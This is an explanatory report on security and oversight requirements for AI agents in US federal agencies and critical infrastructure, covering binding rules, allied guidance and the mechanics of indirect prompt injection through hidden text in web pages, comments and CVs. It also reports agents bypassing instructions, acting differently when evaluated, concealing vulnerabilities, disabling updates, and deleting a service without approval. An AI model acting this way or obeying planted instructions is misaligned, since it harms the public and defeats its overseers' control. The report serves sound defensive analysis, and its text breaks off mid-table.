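# Security and oversight requirements for AI agents in federal agencies and critical infrastructure: browsing, code execution and API access

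## What an AI agent is, and how agencies and infrastructure operators use one

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, with limited human direction. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and then waits, an agent can open a web page, write and run a program, or change a record in another system, and it uses each result to choose the next step. During 2025 and 2026, US federal agencies began to use agents for work ranging from handling taxpayers' requests to helping defend military networks. Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power, water and transport systems, have started to use them too.

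An agent's access makes it useful but also determines how much harm it can do when it makes a mistake or an attacker misleads it. An agency that deploys an agent therefore has to decide what the agent may read and change, which actions need a person's approval, and how staff can stop it.

Official definitions help little with those decisions. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a technology assessment from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, defines AI agents as systems that create content and also work autonomously on complex tasks, making decisions as conditions change. That definition arguably covers both a tool that drafts memos from a folder of files and one that reconfigures a network. Most of the difference in risk between them comes from what the surrounding software allows the model to do.

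### The loop

The model inside an agent is usually a large language model, which produces text. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that passes it information, runs its tool calls and can enforce limits. A tool call is a structured request from the model that names a tool and gives the details the tool needs, which the harness turns into an action.

Suppose a clerk asks an agent to find out why a veteran's benefit payment went to an old address. The harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model will work from: the clerk's request, the agency's standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model then generates a tool call, such as a lookup of the veteran's file. The harness sends the lookup to the records system with the agent's credentials, and the system returns the file or an error. The harness adds that result to the context and runs the model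 again. The model may next generate a call to the payments system, then one that corrects the address. The loop ends when the model generates an answer for the clerk instead of another call, or when the harness reaches a preset limit on steps, time or cost.

This loop can run without a person after the first request. If the agency wants the clerk to approve the change of address, someone has to program the harness to stop and wait for that approval.

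Working systems often have more parts. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes agents with memory, planning workflows, outside data sources and triggers, which are conditions that prompt an agent to act. Some agents create sub-agents and give them pieces of the job.

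The loop has a built-in weakness because the model receives the clerk's request and the contents of the file as one body of text, with no reliable boundary between instructions and information. An attacker who can add a sentence to the file can try to pass it off as an instruction, which security researchers call prompt injection.

### Where a limit can sit

An agency that wants to prevent an agent from deleting security logs can change the model, the harness, or the server that holds the logs.

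Acting on the model means training it to refuse, which is mostly the developer's job, or writing a rule into its standing instructions. This often works, but nobody can test every wording or situation that might cause the model to fail to refuse or to break the rule. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may bypass their instructions to reach an objective and may behave differently during an evaluation, so some doubt remains even when an agent passes its tests.

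The harness offers firmer ground. It can compare every tool call with an allowlist, a list of the only destinations, tools or commands that the agency permits, and refuse anything else. The log server can enforce the rule too, if its administrators give the agent's account the right to add entries and no right to delete them. Both checks look only at the request. A model that has misunderstood its task, or that an attacker has steered, meets the same refusal as any other, which is why these limits do not depend on the model's good behavior. (Some harnesses ask a second AI model to judge each call. That check does depend on a model's behavior, and an agency should not count it as a fixed rule.)

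Fixed rules fail differently, because they permit whatever their author forgot to forbid. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, a company gives an agent that installs software patches broad write access to the file system. An insider with no special privileges asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) recounts a Financial Times report about Kiro, an Amazon Web Services agent that purportedly chose to upgrade a service by deleting it and starting over. Kiro could do this without anyone's approval, and the outage lasted 13 hours.

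### Browsing, code execution and API access

Browsing exposes the model to text and images from anyone who can publish a page, so strangers write part of its context. Browsing also sends information out, which is easier to overlook. If an agent opens a link whose address contains a case number, it sends that number to the site's owner. Search terms and web forms can also leak information. If the agent uses a browser where an employee is already signed in, it can act as that employee.

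An agent that executes code takes in files, program output and any software packages it downloads. Depending on the machine, the programs it runs can delete files, open network connections or use up computing power. An allowlist of tools does little to limit this, because the single entry "run a program" covers anything a program can do. Engineers therefore run the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to files, networks and credentials.

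An API (application programming interface) lets one program request data or an action from another. Through an API, an agent can read records, many of them confidential, including free-text fields that a member of the public may have filled in. It can also take official actions, such as making a payment, changing someone's eligibility, or sending an email from an agency address. An agent can do fewer things through an API than by running code, because the owner of the receiving system fixed the available operations in advance, but a single call can move money or end a benefit.

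A mistake in one of these channels can cause harm through another. An agent that only browses gives an attacker little to steal or damage, but if it can also call a payments system's API, the author of a web page it reads may be able to trick it into sending money.

### Least privilege and zero trust

Least privilege is the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. The agent that looks into a misdirected payment needs only one veteran's file, and only for a few minutes. Organizations often grant too much access at the design stage, and the Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. In August 2026, as the Agriculture Department began its pilots, its chief information security officer, Tony Brannum, said that giving an agent "access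 to everything" belonged to "the old days", MeriTalk reported.

Zero trust is the rule that a system should not trust a request because of where it comes from. Older networks tended to check people at the edge and trust whatever was already inside. Under zero trust, each system checks who is making a request and whether they may have what they requested, and it checks again for later requests. Repeated checks matter for agents, which can make hundreds of calls after one login. If a system checks permissions only at startup, an attacker who takes over a component later can keep using the old approval.

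However, zero trust canndetermine whether an attacker's text prompted a request. It can verify only that the request comes from the agency's own agent and that the agent has permission to make it. When an attacker has steered the agent, its identity is still genuine and the audit log looks normal, so the damage is limited only by what the agent can access.

### Agents in civilian agencies

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency management, collects a yearly inventory of federal AI uses. The 2025 inventory has 3,611 entries. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* puts growth since 2024 at nearly 70 percent. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) puts it at 105 percent because it uses an earlier, lower count for 2024. Both figures probably overstate the growth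 in actual use. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, an increase its spokeswoman attributed to broader reporting.

These totals cover all kinds of AI and do not count agents separately. They also include unfinished systems. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines "pre-deployment" entries as those still in development or acquisition, "pilot" entries as those in a limited test, and "deployed" entries as those that support the agency's work. "Deployed" covers uses an agency has authorized as well as those it employs, so even that label is weak evidence of daily use. Global Government Forum counted 1,818 of the 3,611 entries as deployed or in pilots. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that nearly 60 percent of the entries with a known stage had not advanced beyond a pilot.

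Some uses of agents have no separate entry in the inventory. OMB lets agencies report common commercial uses collectively, including generating code, booking travel and managing security controls, all of which an agent can do. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt from the inventory.

A few civilian agencies regularly use AI agents. ExecutiveGov's *Is the Federal Workforce Ready for AI Agents?* (2026) reports that agents at the Food and Drug Administration help staff with meetings, pre-market reviews and surveillance of products already on sale. Agents at the Department of Veterans Affairs collect patient information at its virtual contact center. Three offices of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) use agents from the software company Salesforce to process customer requests. A Salesforce executive said the IRS agents will not disburse funds or make final decisions.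 It would be more useful to know whether the agents' accounts allow either action, because the executive's statement describes only how the company expects them to behave.

The Transportation Department's project is somewhere between a trial and a service. The department's senior AI adviser, Anil Chaudhry, said it had used agents from several companies to spot foreign carriers operating outside the commercial zones open to them. MeriTalk reported that the system produced photographic evidence that officials could use when a carrier next returned to the border, so they did not have to try to stop it on the road. Chaudhry did not say how many carriers the agents had spotted. Another use, having agents contact rental companies to verify reports of stolen cars, was still only a suggestion.

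Other projects are at an early stage. FedScoop's *HHS’s reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff ‘shortage’* describes a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention pilot of Deep Research, an OpenAI agent that gathers material and writes reports. In an internal study, 94 percent of prompts produced reports rated successful, most of them within half an hour. An agent for answering public-records requests and another for staff questions about ethics rules had not yet reached the pilot stage. Still, the previous year's inventories listed only a handful of agents across the whole government.

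Similarly, 15 percent of federal technology executives in one survey said they had implemented agents, and 53 percent were exploring or piloting them. ServiceNow, which sells agent software, sponsored the survey, so the numbers deserve some caution. Growth may also slow as introductory discounts run out. GAO's chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, expects federal AI use to drop off over eight to ten months as a result, according to ExecutiveGov's *Agencies Urged to Manage AI Costs as Pricing Deals Expire*.

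### Agents in defense

The numbers are far larger at the Pentagon. In early 2026 it added a Google tool called Agent Designer to GenAI.mil, its in-house AI platform. In *Launch of Agent Designer*, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) offered the tool to all 3 million personnel, with no coding experience needed. By mid-April, personnel had built over 103,000 agents and run 1.1 million sessions, an official told Breaking Defense. *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a Google-sponsored page on Defense One, later put the total at more than half a million.

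A session is one person using one agent once, so the April figures come to only about eleven uses per agent, and a few popular agents may account for many of them. Some of the most popular agents draft routine staff documents, which a person is expected to review. The agents have an authorization to operate (a senior official's formal acceptance of the risk of running a system) for unclassified work only. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports that GenAI.mil had 1.7 million users by July, and *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports that it had more than 2 million in one week by September, but many of those people may never have used an agent.

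A smaller number of military agents do more consequential work. Army Cyber Command is building what its commander calls an agent workforce to run, defend and attack networks. It began in April 2026 with a handful of roles and now maps out an entire cyber protection team. Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank said in October that a human was in the loop for all of this work, and that the command was deciding week by week which tasks could go ahead without one, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026).

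An agent that an Army team built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut one cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, according to the team leader's account in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. Edwards reported that the Pentagon is also piloting agents that automate parts of the authorization process.

### What is different about government and infrastructure

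There is much less evidence on how utilities and other infrastructure operators use agents. OMB's inventory covers federal agencies, not power companies or city waterworks. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners state that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and support mission-critical work, but they give no figures, so their statement doesn't show how many agents sort maintenance tickets and how many work close to physical equipment.

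Taxpayers can't leave the IRS if it deploys a bad agent, the way customers can leave a company. Federal agencies also handle so many cases that even a low error rate can produce many mistakes. The agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid processes 4 to 5 million claims a day, according to FedTech's *Amid Historic Staffing Lows, AI Augments Federal Workers* (2026). A system that wrongly flagged one claim in a thousand would make 4,000 to 5,000 such errors every day.

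Agencies also have the legal power to deny benefits, open audits and detain people, so an AI agent's error can become an official decision before anyone notices. OMB labels an AI use "high-impact" when it serves as the principal basis for certain consequential decisions, and the 2025 inventory has 445 entries with that label. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

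The systems behind these decisions are often old. The IRS still has code in a 60-year-old programming language, and FedTech describes AI tools that rewrite it. Software that old may have no way to give an agent a narrow, temporary permission. An agency can then rely on the harness alone to limit the agent, or grant far more access than the task needs.

In critical infrastructure, an agent's tool calls can have physical consequences. They can operate equipment such as pumps, breakers and valves through operational technology, the computers that monitor or control it. Staff cannot recall water that a pump has already sent into the mains the way they can restore a deleted record from a backup.

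## Which requirements are binding and which are advice

None of the main binding rules on federal computer security or federal AI deals specifically with agents. An agency that wants to deploy an agent has to work from a general security law, White House memoranda about all kinds of AI, and an order about software patches. The documents that discuss agents in detail are advice, which agencies can lawfully ignore.

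Agency officials must comply with binding requirements, and OMB, inspectors general and Congress can press them to do so, but members of the public mostly can't. OMB's main AI memorandum says it creates no rights for the public, and President Trump's June 2026 order on AI security contains a similar clause. Agencies also break binding rules fairly often. In 2023 GAO found that more than a dozen of them had missed the most basic requirements of an earlier White House memo on logging, according to FedScoop's *OMB swaps Biden-era cyber memo for new prioritized logging tactic*.

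### The security law and the authorization to operate

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) ranks highest, because only Congress can change it. Under FISMA, the head of each agency must protect the agency's information and systems in proportion to the harm that a breach or outage would cause. This duty extends to systems that contractors run for the agency, so it still applies when an agency rents an AI agent from a vendor. Congress left the technical details to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes federal security standards.

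NIST's catalog of security controls, SP 800-53, has more than a thousand entries, ranging from locked doors to audit logs. It binds agencies indirectly, because a mandatory federal standard requires them to choose their controls from it. An agency rates each system low, moderate or high according to the damage a failure could do. The agency starts with NIST's baseline controls for that rating, then adds or drops some to fit the system and records why. A water company can use the same catalog, but FISMA doesn't require it to.

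An agency shows that it has done this work when it seeks an authorization to operate. The staff who run a system describe what it contains and how they have implemented each control. Assessors test the controls and list the failures. A senior official then decides whether the agency can accept the remaining risk, and grants or refuses authorization. The official may grant it despite known weaknesses, usually with a plan to fix them, so an authorized agent may still be insecure.

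OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025) requires agencies to keep following the existing authorization rules for AI systems. Under the memo, accepting the risks of a particular AI use is a separate process. An agent that affects people's rights can therefore need two approvals, one for the system's security and one for its use of AI, possibly from different officials.

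Authorization doesn't suit agents well, because an official authorizes a system and employees may then create any number of agents inside it. Nobody could have carefully reviewed each of the Pentagon's more than 100,000 agents, so the authorization presumably covers the platform. An agency is supposed to reassess a system after a significant change, but it largely decides for itself whether connecting another agent to a database counts as significant.

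### OMB's memoranda on AI

M-25-21 applies across the executive branch, including the independent regulators, but not to AI that is part of a national security system. It covers AI agents, though it never uses that term, because OMB's definition of AI includes fully autonomous systems.

OMB applies its strictest requirements to high-impact AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect matters such as civil rights, safety, access to government services or critical infrastructure. It presumes that 15 categories of use are high-impact, including safety-critical functions of infrastructure and decisions about whether someone keeps a benefit.

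For each high-impact use, an agency must test the system before deployment, write an impact assessment, and have someone outside the development team review the assessment. It must also monitor the system, train its operators, provide suitable human oversight, take feedback, and offer appeals where appropriate. Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to document all of this. If a high-impact use doesn't comply, the agency must stop it.

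Pilots are exempt from these duties if they are small and short and the agency's chief AI officer has certified them, although the agency should still apply the practices where it can. This exemption matters for agents because so many of them are pilots. The chief AI officer can also waive a practice that would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations, and must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days. The intelligence agencies don't have to follow the high-impact practices.

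The phrase "principal basis" may give agencies the most room to treat an AI use as outside the high-impact category. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, told agencies that using AI to help evaluate applicants probably falls outside that category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). But OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes pre-employment screening. The two positions are compatible only if a person actually makes the decision and the AI just assists.

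With agents, it is harder to establish whether AI output is the principal basis for a decision. An agent might choose which files to read, summarize them, and draft a recommendation that a clerk signs in thirty seconds. No single output looks like the principal basis, but the clerk has seen only what the agent selected.

Two other memoranda cover purchasing. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025) sets general rules for buying AI. According to OECD (2026), its aims are a competitive American market without lock-in to one vendor, attention to performance and risk, and involvement of officials from across the agency.

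OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04, 2025) adds requirements for large language models. It mainly concerns truthfulness and ideological neutrality, but security staff may still find it useful. Vendors must document how they trained the model and reduced its risks, and must supply its scores on tests of accuracy and bias, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. Those scores don't measure how well an agent resists prompt injection. The memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it, and it exempts models agencies obtain under a free open-source license.

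M-25-21 and M-25-22 appear to still be in force. OMB's list of memoranda included no replacement for either in early July 2026, and OPM was still interpreting the high-impact category in late August.

National security agencies follow a different policy. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Trump issued a memorandum telling them to speed up their use of AI. The memorandum replaced the previous administration's national security memorandum on AI. One of its four pillars is assurance, which means AI systems should be reliable, controllable and safe from unauthorized interference.

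### The June 2026 directive

FISMA also allows the Department of Homeland Security, through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), to issue binding operational directives, which civilian agencies must follow. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave CISA 30 days to release directives and other guidance to speed up the defense of civilian federal systems, expand programs that provide AI-enabled defensive tools, and help agencies, states and infrastructure operators get access to such tools. These aims did not include securing the AI agents that agencies themselves run.

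The day after Trump signed the order, Federal News Network reported that CISA was expected to direct agencies to secure large language models. The directive that followed on June 10, BOD 26-04, is about patching ordinary software. CISA (2026) describes it as requiring agencies to fix high-risk vulnerabilities quickly while putting off lower-risk ones. AI is relevant mainly as a reason to patch quickly, because new models could help attackers find and exploit flaws before agencies fix them.

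An agency must now ask four questions about each flaw:

- Is the vulnerable software exposed to the internet?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalog of those that attackers are known to have exploited?
- Can an attacker automate the exploit?
- How much control of the system would the attacker gain?

The worst flaws now have a three-day deadline. Federal deadlines used to average two to three weeks. A flaw gets the three-day deadline if it meets at least three of the four criteria, according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026).

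CISA tried the scheme on one civilian agency's vulnerabilities. About 1 percent needed a patch within three days, and more than 60 percent could wait for the next regular update. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's catalog of exploited flaws, welcomed the clearer criteria but doubted that more than a hundred agencies could meet a three-day deadline. Agencies had 180 days, until December 7, 2026, to begin.

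The directive does require agencies to patch an agent's harness, the browser it drives and the operating system of its sandbox, like any other software. But there is usually no patch for a model's tendency to follow instructions hidden in a web page, so a patching deadline doesn't help with that problem.

No directive on running agents seems to have followed. In October there was also still a gap for operational technology (OT), the computers that control physical equipment. A coalition was urging CISA to issue a directive on federal OT, according to Starks (2026) in *Here’s how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT*. CISA's directives don't bind private utilities, which answer to the rules of their own sectors, where such rules exist.

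### What FedRAMP certification covers

Agencies usually rent AI models from cloud providers. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) reviews the security of cloud services once, so agencies don't each have to repeat the review. Congress wrote the program into law in 2022, and agencies must generally use it for cloud services that handle federal information.

To get a product certified, the provider supplies evidence about how it protects the service, including which of its employees can reach customers' data, how it encrypts that data, and how it finds and fixes vulnerabilities. Other agencies can then presume that the certification assessment is adequate, but an official at each agency still has to authorize that agency's use of the product.

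Certification therefore covers the provider's side of the arrangement. The agency decides which records the agent can open, which tools it can call, whose account it uses, and when it needs a person's approval. If an agency connects a certified model to a payment system and lets it change bank details, FedRAMP has not reviewed that decision. A connector from another company may also fall outside the certified service. Even if the provider's data center is secure, the model can still follow malicious instructions in an email.

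The June directive affects cloud providers through FedRAMP and contracts. FedRAMP (2026) made its new rules on detecting and reporting vulnerabilities mandatory by December 7, 2026, to match CISA's approach. The directive does not apply directly to contractors, but CISA told agencies to review their contracts with those that support or operate agency systems, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

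### The allied guidance on agents

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026, is the fullest official advice on agents. Two American agencies, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), wrote it with the Australian Signals Directorate and the other cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. It doesn't oblige anyone to act, because it tells organizations what they "should" do and carries a disclaimer that it is general in nature. CISA could have made some of the same content binding on civilian agencies by issuing a directive.

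The guidance groups the risks into five categories, most of which concern how an organization sets up an agent more than the model itself.

Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than it needs. In one scenario, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over a minor tool connected to the agent gains all of that access and can alter contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert.

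Design and configuration risks come from careless setup, such as adding another company's component without checking what it can do. Poor separation between agents makes these risks worse, because an attacker who gets into an agent that sorts support tickets may then be able to reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.

Behavior risks are those in which an agent does something its developers didn't intend, whether or not an attacker is involved. For example, an agent told to maximize a system's uptime might disable security updates because they require a restart. These risks also include deception, such as an agent concealing a vulnerability it has found.

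Structural risks come from the connections among agents, tools and data. One agent can invent a result, a second can accept it as fact, and a third can act on it.

Accountability risks concern what happens after an error. If several agents jointly approve a payment that turns out to be wrong, investigators may have only partial logs and no clear way to tell which step caused the error.

The paper's central recommendation is that organizations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. It also advises organizations to consider whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, since simplifying or eliminating the task may be safer. It recommends that, until security practices, tests and standards mature, organizations put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency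 gains".

Some federal agents already fall outside that limit on any ordinary reading. The Department of Veterans Affairs uses agents to collect patient information, which is sensitive. Army Cyber Command is building agents to defend and attack networks.

However, the guidance is not entirely consistent about how firmly it limits agents to low-risk tasks. It also recommends widening an agent's access in stages as experience grows and requiring a person's approval for high-stakes actions, neither of which would be needed if agents only ever did low-risk tasks. The guidance probably means that an organization should start with low-risk tasks and needs good evidence before moving beyond them.

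Advice to AI developers is also voluntary. For example, in October 2026 CISA, the NSA and other agencies urged AI companies to strengthen the sandboxes where they test models (CyberScoop, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, 2026).

### The control overlays NIST has not yet drafted

NIST has a project on control overlays that could turn general security controls into specific instructions for agents. An overlay is a version of the SP 800-53 catalog tailored to one kind of system. It can drop controls that don't apply, add others, and explain how to carry out the rest. An overlay for agents might, for example, spell out what "least privilege" means for software that chooses its own next step.

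NIST proposed five overlays in an August 2025 concept paper. They would cover systems with a single agent, systems with several agents, generative AI assistants, predictive AI, and the work of AI developers.

More than a year later, neither agent overlay existed even as a public draft. The project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, was last updated on October 20, 2026. The only overlay text on it is an annotated outline for predictive AI, which NIST posted in January for discussion at a workshop. An annotated outline comes before a first public draft, and agencies would normally expect at least one round of comments after that. NIST calls the overlays guidelines, so even a finished one would be mandatory only if OMB or an individual agency required it.

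The project's odd title comes from an executive order. On September 29, 2026, Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in official communications, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump mandates 'super intelligence' replace 'AI' in US government*. The order exempts the text of statutes. NIST therefore renamed its overlay project, formerly Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, but did not change its earlier publications. The State Department applies the new wording to emails, speeches, websites and official titles, according to *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026).

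The change did not alter any security requirement. In a recent federal document, "SI agent" means an AI agent and doesn't imply that the system is smarter than people. Anyone searching for federal rules now has to use both terms.

### The rules applied to one agent

Suppose the Department of Veterans Affairs wants to deploy the agent from the earlier example, which finds out why a benefit payment went to an old address and can correct the record. The department rates the system moderate. The table lists the main requirements that would already apply and a question each one leaves open.

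| Existing requirement | What the department must do | What no agent-specific rule settles |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization to operate | Place the agent in a system that an official has authorized, and reassess after significant changes | Whether a new tool or a vendor's model update is a significant change |
| Least privilege (SP 800-53) | Limit the agent's account to the access its task needs | Whether the agent should have its own permissions or borrow the clerk's |
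| Input validation (SP 800-53) | Check that incoming data has the expected form | How to handle a normal-looking sentence that works as an instruction |
| Logging (SP 800-53 and OMB's 2026 logging memo) | Record the events the agency has identified as important | Whether to keep everything the model read before it acted |
| Federal records law | Preserve material that qualifies as a record | Which of the agent's intermediate drafts and tool calls qualify |
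| M-25-21 | Decide whether the use is high-impact and, if so, apply the minimum practices | Which step in a long chain is the "principal basis" for an action |
| BOD 26-04 | Patch the surrounding software by the deadline | What to do about a weakness in the model that has no patch |

The department can satisfy the input validation control and still be exposed to planted instructions. Programmers designed input validation for data with a predictable form, such as a date or a nine-digit number, and a program can reject a date with letters in it. A veteran's letter has no predictable form, so if someone has added an instruction to send payments to a different account, it passes the check as ordinary English.

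The National Archives concluded in August 2026 that using AI doesn't automatically create a federal record and that no single approach suits every agency, according to *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (Graham, 2026). The department therefore has to decide what to keep about an agent that made nine tool calls before changing an address.

Whether the agent is high-impact is also debatable. OMB presumes that deciding a person's continued eligibility for benefits is high-impact, and correcting an address doesn't decide eligibility. But a wrong address can stop payments from arriving, and OMB's general definition includes significant effects on access to critical government resources. A cautious department would apply the minimum practices, though it could reasonably argue that they aren't required.

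If the department treats the use as high-impact, it must also plan to reassess the agent after a significant modification, which OMB defines as a change that alters the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading. When a vendor replaces the underlying model, the department may have to test the agent again to find out whether the change meets that definition.

### Speed and containment

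The White House thinks agencies are too slow to adopt AI. In M-25-21, OMB tells them to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements" and to let officials at the lowest appropriate level accept risk. In its hiring memo, OPM criticized agencies for being too cautious about the high-impact label. When OMB replaced the old logging memo in May 2026, it argued that the amount of data agencies had to keep was costly and hard to manage.

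This view has merit, because delay harms people too, such as the veteran whose payment is still going to the wrong house. Delay can also weaken security, because attackers have AI whether or not agencies do. Federal News Network reported that Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, wants civilian agencies to have a shared AI platform partly to help them find and fix vulnerabilities faster.

The cyber agencies argue for containment because agents are unpredictable. An agency can't list everything an agent might do, and the available tests capture only part of what happens in real use. They say it should therefore limit the possible damage in advance and prefer actions that staff can undo. Nick Marinos, GAO's managing director for IT and cybersecurity, warned that automated systems used in security work could make bad decisions from inaccurate or incomplete data and create new vulnerabilities,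 according to ExecutiveGov. A GAO official also suggested that Congress revisit FISMA in 2027 because of AI.

CISA is on both sides of this dispute because it endorsed the advice that agents should do only low-risk work, and a month later the president ordered the agency to spread AI tools across the government.

OMB objects mostly to paperwork and layers of approval, while the allied guidance mostly concerns what an agent can technically reach, so an agency could shorten its forms and still refuse to let an agent delete logs. The two conflict most when an agent needs risky access to be useful. For example, an agent that can't change an address is safer, but a clerk then has to make the change. Neither OMB's memo nor the allied guidance estimates how much delay compliance causes or how much harm containment prevents, so an agency has to weigh delay against harm without much evidence.

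There is also no good evidence on how ready agencies are. According to ExecutiveGov, the research firm Market Connections carried out a ServiceNow-sponsored survey of federal technology executives. The survey measured interest in agents, which doesn't show readiness, because an executive can be piloting an agent without knowing what its account is allowed to do.

GAO warned in March 2026 that workforce cuts had left the IRS with fewer people able to develop and support AI tools, and that the IRS had no plan to close the gap. CISA's staff has also shrunk under the Trump administration, from about 3,400 to 2,200. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Congress in June that the agency needs about 2,800 people to do its job.

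## Browsing: instructions hidden in web pages and messages

Security researchers call a prompt injection indirect when the planted text reaches the model through a web page, email or file that the agent reads. The attacker doesn't need an account on any agency system.

Suppose an agency uses an agent to summarize public comments on a proposed rule. Somebody submits a document containing an instruction to AI systems in white text, which a human reader sees as a blank line. When an employee asks the agent to summarize the day's comments, the harness adds all the document's text to the context, and the model's next output sometimes follows the hidden instruction. If that output is a tool call, the harness runs it with the agent's credentials. The employee still gets a summary, which may look normal.

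The attacker may not need a tool call to do harm. If the planted sentence gets the model to leave certain objections out of its summary, the omission could mislead senior officials, who may read only the summary.

The security company Zscaler has already found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments, though this doesn't show that any agent sent one (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*).

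### Why the database fix doesn't work here

Programmers have dealt with a similar-looking problem before, called SQL injection. Many websites build database commands in a language called SQL and insert whatever a visitor typed. If a visitor types a fragment of SQL into the surname box, a badly written site passes it along and the database runs it. A reliable fix is the parameterized query, in which the site first sends the database a command with a blank where the surname goes. The database parses that command before filling in the blank, so it treats whatever the visitor typed as a surname and not as part of the command.

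A language model has no step that separates instructions from data. David C points out in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens so far. A harness can label a web page as data, but the label is just more text, and the model may not give it the weight the developer intended.

David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. Programmers can usually repair an ordinary one, but he argues that with a language model they can only make the trick less likely to succeed and limit what it achieves. If an organization can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, the job may not suit a language model. OpenAI also conceded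 in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

### Agencies have to read what the public sends

Federal agencies generally have to consider comments on their proposed rules, process applications and answer records requests, whoever sends them, while a company can ignore email from strangers. Some of the agents described earlier handle such material or may soon, including those at the Veterans Affairs contact center and the planned agent for public-records requests. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's pilot of Deep Research reads the open web. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV to get past an AI screener. Federal hiring offices may want to consider this risk now that OPM is encouraging them to use AI on applications.

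Attackers can also try as often as they like. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues that real attackers have a harder time than the ones in its tests, because they don't know how their target is set up and repeated attempts raise the chance that someone notices. That is probably true of a corporate inbox, but a hundred variations on one document might not stand out in a comment portal that routinely receives thousands of near-identical letters from organized campaigns. The attacker would still have trouble finding out which version worked.

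Nobody seems to have publicly reported a successful attack on a federal agency's AI agent through a public comment, and officials and vendors discuss the threat in general terms. At a Washington event that MeriTalk (2026) covered in October, Felipe Fernandez, chief technology officer of the security vendor Fortinet Federal, called prompt injection a realistic threat to agencies and said, "You can't expect the model to protect itself." Published tests mostly support his claim, though his company sells protection.

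### How often the attacks work

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 includes the test that most closely resembles an agency's use of a browsing agent. Anthropic built 110 web environments and kept them out of the model's training. Professional red teamers, who attack systems to test them, had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic then ran the same attacks against its newer models, and a program in each environment checked whether the injection had succeeded.

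Anthropic ran this test with and without "auto mode", its strongest set of safeguards. Auto mode uses probes to scan incoming pages and tool results for planted instructions, and a classifier to block dangerous tool calls.

In computer-use tests, the agent operates a graphical interface much as a person would. The security company Gray Swan also runs a benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST that has run its own agent hijacking tests. The benchmark uses 1,804 attacks that people submitted to public competitions, across 37 scenarios in coding, tool use and computer use. An attack counts only if it gets the agent to do serious harm, such as leaking private data or destroying files. VentureBeat reported an older computer-use result, from February 2026, that shows what persistent attackers can achieve.

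| Agent | Design | Attempts | Injection defenses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, browser (Anthropic) | 110 environments, attacks developed against an older model | 10 per environment | Off | 2.64% of attempts worked, in 10 environments |
| Claude Fable 5.1, browser (Anthropic) | Same | 10 per environment | Auto mode | None worked |
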